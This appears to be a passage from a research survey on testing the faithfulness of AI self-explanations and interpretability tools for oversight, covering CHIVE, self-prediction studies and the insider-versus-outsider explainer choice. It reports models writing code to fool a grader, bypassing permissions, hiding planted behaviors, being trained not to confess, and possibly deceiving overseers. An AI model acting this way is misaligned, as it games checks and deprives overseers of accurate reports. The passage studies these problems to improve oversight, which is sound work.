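Karvonen and colleagues let predictors read activations but not change them. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment it was supposed to predict, and one that could steer the actor would come close to doing so. The ban makes sense, but it also rules out the kind of steering experiment that gave some of the best evidence for NLAs, so the result applies only to what predictors can learn by reading these tools' output. The highest possible score is also unclear, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

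The same tools had helped auditors find some planted behaviors, which can leave traces in the activations that match nothing in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

Overseers most need these tools when they can't check a cause by editing the prompt, so CHIVE is only a proxy for that use. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of its behaviors are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or unusual choices in a story. In its system cards, Anthropic uses the tools to study more sophisticated conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader. The model may represent such conduct more distinctly. The system cards often report what a model believed, for example that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Such a report is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without the belief, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and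 colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence for now. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one of the researchers called this a fair test and said it had lowered their opinion of the tools. The researcher added that the test favors methods that use only inputs and outputs, because investigators can edit every cause in it. Reading activations might help more where suitable edits are hard to make. For instance, it is hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone, so it is hard to find out whether a model refrains because it suspects a test.

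A common defense of these tools is that they suggest causes for researchers to test, even if they can't confirm those causes. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases from the NLA paper, including the replies in Russian and the ignored tool result. They described each behavior without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predated the paper, and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10.

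This weakens one of the best arguments for NLAs, that they lead to explanations nobody would have thought to look for. However, the people who described the behaviors knew the answers, and their wording may have revealed part of them. An NLA could still help an auditor choose among several guesses, although it gave no gain on that task in CHIVE.

### Training models on the results

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and a claim about an edit, and trained it to say whether the claim was true. They trained Qwen3-8B using investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B using its own investigations of itself, so any improvement in the larger model can't come from copying a stronger investigator.

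The researchers first tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In some prompts, the user asked whether someone had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. In others, an exam question came with a cue, such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers asked each model whether removing the hint would change its answer, and removed it to check. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

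| Model answering | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
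| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always said the hint had changed its answer, while the large model hardly ever did. Training clearly helped both, but the large model still missed most of the cases in which a hint had changed its answer. Its probabilities distinguished these cases from the others better than its yes-or-no answers did, so a lower threshold for answering yes would have caught more of them.

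Both models also improved substantially on new CHIVE investigations, including some built from a different source, an automated tool that runs models through safety-related scenarios. In each test, they scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. Training therefore made them about as good at predicting their own behavior as a capable outside reader.

A yes-or-no answer about one edit has limited use, because someone has to think of the edit and could then try it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full explanations, with each cause supported by an experiment and its result. On the hint questions, the large model's accuracy in attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59 to 68 percent. The small model didn't improve. After training, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had mattered and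 82 percent where it hadn't.

On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker predictors but made the strongest ones predict worse than they did with the transcript alone. The explanations confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. The models seem to have learned what a good investigation looks like better than how to reach its findings.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE's method to create a reinforcement learning task. The model estimates how likely a behavior is after an edit, and it earns a higher reward the closer its estimate is to the measured rate. Training on this task and on multiple-choice questions about the model's future replies raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.82 on five new tests, including detecting flattery and cheating on code, when the model reasoned before answering.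 The best results, an average of 0.91, came from answering without reasoning.

### False explanations that score well and true ones that don't

An explanation can improve predictions by naming something that is only correlated with the cause. The bank's loan model decides by postcode and never uses income, but the income explanation matches its decisions for 90 percent of ordinary applicants. If predictors were right 70 percent of the time without an explanation, the income explanation could raise this to 90 percent. The normalized gain would be 20/30, or 0.67, nearly twice the best score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

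Whether the test catches a false explanation depends on which altered inputs it uses. Mayne and colleagues prefer real records, because artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients and because changing one fact at a time misses how facts interact. But real records also preserve the correlations that make a false explanation look good. A few pairs of applicants may differ only in postcode, but they will hardly affect an average over thousands of pairs. CHIVE's edits are better at separating a cause from its correlates, since most are meant to change one thing.

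Predictors can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifiers had mislabeled half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the category names, with no examples or explanations, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, evidently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed few predictions, even though some explanations were much more informative than others.

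Hiding the category names forces predictors to use the explanations, but it also rewards explanations that merely reveal those names. Poché and colleagues tried a trivial explanation that named the category behind each anonymous label, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It beat every real method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, using several predictors, and testing more on the actor's mistakes, where a predictor can't succeed by solving the task correctly.

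A true explanation can score zero if the predictor has already inferred the same thing from the code, for example that the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma. The same explanation could still save time for an overseer who can't study every transcript. CHIVE's null result is therefore evidence that a careful reader of the transcript didn't need the tools' descriptions, but not that the descriptions were false.

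A true explanation can lower the score when there are several causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that counterfactual tests miss causes when more than one is enough on its own to produce the effect. If an explanation named only the assets of the family that was ineligible for public housing on two grounds, a predictor would wrongly expect the family to become eligible once the assets changed. Changing either ground alone would leave the family ineligible, so a test like CHIVE's would label a claim about either cause as false. Changing both at once would reveal them, but CHIVE's main set of claims leaves out edits that change more than one thing.

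## Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Mayne and colleagues' predictors did better once they had read the actor's own explanation, but another model's explanation of the same answer might have helped just as much. Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people applies here too. A report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could infer. The *privileged access hypothesis* holds that models can meet this standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines it as the claim that a suitably prompted or trained model can interpret itself using internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior.

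If a model explains itself better than another model can, overseers should get their explanations from the model that acted or a copy of it. Otherwise, they could use an unrelated model without getting worse explanations.

### Predicting one's own answers

The usual test comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behavior, then fine-tuned a second model to predict the first one's behavior, using the same number and mix of examples. If the first model still predicts itself better, it must be using something that the examples don't contain. Each question was about a property of a hypothetical answer, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, because a model asked for the whole answer could have simply given it. The models also had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

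On datasets left out of the training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behavior, its predictions followed the new behavior, even though it had not been trained to predict that behavior. The models needed training on self-prediction first. That training raised GPT-4o's accuracy about itself from 32.6 percent, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer, to 49.4 percent. The method failed when the model had to predict something about a long output, such as a story.

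Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then identifying the property in question. This ability would give a model an advantage over outsiders, but it wouldn't explain why the model would give that answer. The bank's loan model could predict its verdict on any application by processing the application, but the prediction wouldn't show what role postcodes played.

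### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations instead of bare predictions. They replaced each actor's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The predictors came from outside both families. The table shows the normalized gain, averaged over the three best models in each family.

| Actor's family | With the actor's own explanation | With an outside model's explanation | Outside gain as a share of own |
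|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 92% |

The actor's own explanation helped predictors more than the outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. The differences are statistically clear but small. Predictors without an explanation were wrong a little under 30 percent of the time, so the advantage is about one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

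One case shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having worked there for less than three years, and Sonnet on her low pay in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. The altered question gave her a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 then predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still expected her to leave. All five predictors anticipated these answers correctly when they read each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

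The actors' advantage doesn't seem to come only from rereading their own written reasoning. The Gemma 3 models don't write any reasoning before answering, and they still had a small advantage, though it shrank from 0.017 to 0.008 when the researchers included the weaker Gemma models. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 also kept an advantage over each other's explanations with reasoning switched off.

A more serious limitation is that the outside models were explaining *their own* answers. Sonnet had not seen any of GPT-5.2's other decisions and wasn't trying to explain them. An outside model that had studied a few hundred of those decisions might well have noticed that GPT-5.2 gives weight to length of service. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but this comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. GPT-5.2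 may also just have a general opinion that new employees tend to leave, which it could state when asked and apply when deciding without any access to its own processing.

Even the actors' own explanations left out a lot. Some actors answer the same question differently on different tries, so a perfect predictor could have reached a normalized gain of only 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. With the actors' own explanations, the gains were 0.36 and 0.35.

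### Training explainers on the actor's internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, looked for privileged access to a model's internals as well as its behavior. They fine-tuned several explainers on the same actor and compared them. The correct answers came from three standard kinds of experiment:

- *Feature descriptions.* The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word and describes the text that makes the feature fire. The training labels came from a public collection of machine-written ones.
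- *Activation patching.* The actor reads "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the actor's answer changes, and to what.
- *Input ablation.* The actor answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts what the actor would answer without the hint.

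For patching and ablation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to explain themselves and each other. The table shows how often the prediction was exactly right.

| Actor | Task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Input ablation | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
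| Llama 3.1 8B | Input ablation | 63.8% | 56.7% |

On both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model did. As in the earlier work, this depended on training. An untrained Qwen got only 5 percent of the patching questions and 9 percent of the ablation questions exactly right.

Self-simulation could account for much of Qwen's advantage on ablation. Qwen can produce the answer it would give without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Llama has to predict which of four options Qwen would pick, including when Qwen would be wrong. Something similar may have happened with patching. When the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, it still got 59.9 percent right, more than Llama got with the activation. So a good part of Qwen's advantage can't have come from reading that activation, and may have come from processing the prompt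 in the same way as the actor.

### Self or sibling?

The experiment on feature descriptions had more explainers, including models closely related to the actor, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained all the explainers on the actor's features, then also tested them on its whole activations, which were not in the training data. A simulator scored the descriptions of whole activations in much the same way as neuron labels, with the correlation multiplied by 100. For features held out of training, a judge model compared each description with the existing label. The similarity column shows how closely each explainer's activations match the actor's on the same text.

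| Explainer | Similarity to the actor | Score on whole activations | Score on held-out features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the actor) | 100% | 49.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 49.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.5% | 33.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 21.1 | 70.3 |

On whole activations, the actor explained itself more than twice as well as Qwen did and far better than a Llama with almost nine times as many parameters. But Llama 3 8B, a sibling with the same design and very similar training, did just as well, with a gap of 0.4 that is within the margin of error. If being the actor mattered in itself, the actor should have beaten its sibling. When Gemma 2 9B was the actor, its sibling fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 57 on the base model's features, while the base model scored 43. Li, Guo and colleagues report that models with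 activations more similar to the actor's explain it better, but they still describe the overall result as privileged access.

The less similar models also had a handicap that has little to do with self-knowledge. The 70B model's activations are longer lists of numbers than the actor's, so it needed an adapter to convert one into the other. It scored only 12.6 when the adapter started from random values. Training the adapter beforehand to match the two models' activations raised this to 33.8. Qwen got only the random start, so its 21.1 may well understate how well a different model can do. Both models were also compared with a simple program that found the most similar training feature and copied its label. They did much better than the program on held-out features but worse on whole activations, where it scored 38.9. They had evidently learned to describe features but couldn't apply that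 skill to an unfamiliar kind of input.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate selfhood from similarity. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with only one sentence in each pair grammatical. They measured each model's actual preference as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

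where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked each model about the sentences' grammar, then compared its stated judgments with its own measured preferences and with those of every other model. Some of the models were near twins, which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. A model with privileged access should match its own preferences better than it matches its twin's.

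Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better one's judgments matched the other's preferences, and that being the same model added nothing beyond that. A test on predicting the next word gave the same result. However, they didn't train their models to report on themselves, and the studies that found an advantage also found that untrained models do badly. Their result therefore doesn't rule out privileged access in trained models, but it does show that a trained model must outperform a very similar model, not just a dissimilar one, to demonstrate such access.

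*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reading that fits both sides, in which models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can use their own learned concepts. A model could produce these results without being aware of its own processing.

### When the advantage disappears

Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on the more varied behavior they had collected with CHIVE. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, nearly the same pair as Li, Guo and colleagues. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about how edits to a prompt would affect its own behavior and, separately, on the same number of claims about the other model. Neither model, when trained on its own behavior, outperformed the other model trained on that same behavior.

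They aren't sure why the two studies disagree. Privileged access may be fragile, or a model may first have to learn the actor's general habits, which takes more data when the behavior is varied. The self-simulation account suggests another reason. A model has to produce only one letter to predict its answer without a hint, but it would have to simulate a new prompt and much of a long reply to predict whether renaming a function's parameters would prevent an error. The models in *Looking Inward* couldn't predict long outputs either.

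Another 2026 study, *Strangers to Themselves*, found that an outside model predicted models' behavior better than they did themselves. The models predicted how often they would show certain behaviors in a set of evaluations. When they were given a record of their past behavior, their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. Both correlations are weak, but the records evidently helped more than any inside knowledge did.

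A model can also report on itself correctly using only evidence that other models could see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes experiments on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that has just written a sentence can correctly report the temperature it used. But the report depends on the style of the sentence rather than the setting itself, and a different model that reads the same text can infer the temperature just as accurately.

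Some evidence suggests that models have access to information about themselves that no reader of their text could have. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the most direct evidence is that models sometimes notice a concept researchers have injected into their activations, even without training for this. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but not universal or reliable. That seems right, although even the positive results mostly concern what a model contains or would answer, and much less often why it answers as it does.

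### Choosing an insider or an outsider

Using the actor or a copy of it as the explainer makes the most sense when the job is to read activations. Self-explainers also need less training data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 89 percent of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen reached 46 percent of its own final score, which was much lower. For explanations in ordinary language, the actor or its copy has a small enough advantage that an overseer could reasonably give it up for a more independent explainer.

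The explainer's independence matters partly because a model can repeat its own mistake while explaining it. If the names "max" and "min" lead Gemma to misread a function, they may well mislead it again when someone asks about the error.

Another model may have the same blind spot, though. In Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its own stated principle when the men and women swapped places. Claude Opus 4.5, from a different company, behaved similarly and gave a similarly misleading explanation. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. An overseer who had asked Opus to check GPT-5.2's explanation might have received much the same explanation back.

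The actor may also have a motive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues' data showed little sign of this. On questions about people's incomes, explanations misled all five predictors no more often when the altered question changed the person's race, sex or age, which a model might be expected to hide. On questions about cancer recurrence, they did so 1.8 times as often when the altered question changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy, so the models seem to have had trouble putting some medical judgments into words. But these models had no obvious reason to conceal anything, and the researchers leave open whether explanations would be as faithful from models that did. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their 56 models not to confess, and a self-explainer copied from one of them might not confess either. Li, Guo and colleagues warn that better self-knowledge might make a misaligned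 model better at deceiving, and that accurate self-reports could lead overseers to rely on them too much.

Training the actor to explain itself also changes the actor, so the explanations come from a slightly different model than the one whose behavior the overseer wanted to understand. Karvonen and colleagues penalized any departure from the original model's outputs on ordinary conversations. This kept Qwen3-8B's behavior almost the same but didn't make the model's predictions about itself more accurate.

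The results for Llama 3 8B suggest a compromise in which the explainer is a close sibling of the actor, such as a version saved before the training that developers suspect caused the problem. It should read the actor's activations nearly as well as the actor could, without the habits or motives the actor acquired later. Bersia and Gaintseva's hidden-word experiment offers some support, since oracles trained on the original model named the word far more often than oracles trained on an actor that was hiding it. But the experiment used small models with simple secrets, and a sibling doesn't protect against faults that existed before the two versions separated.
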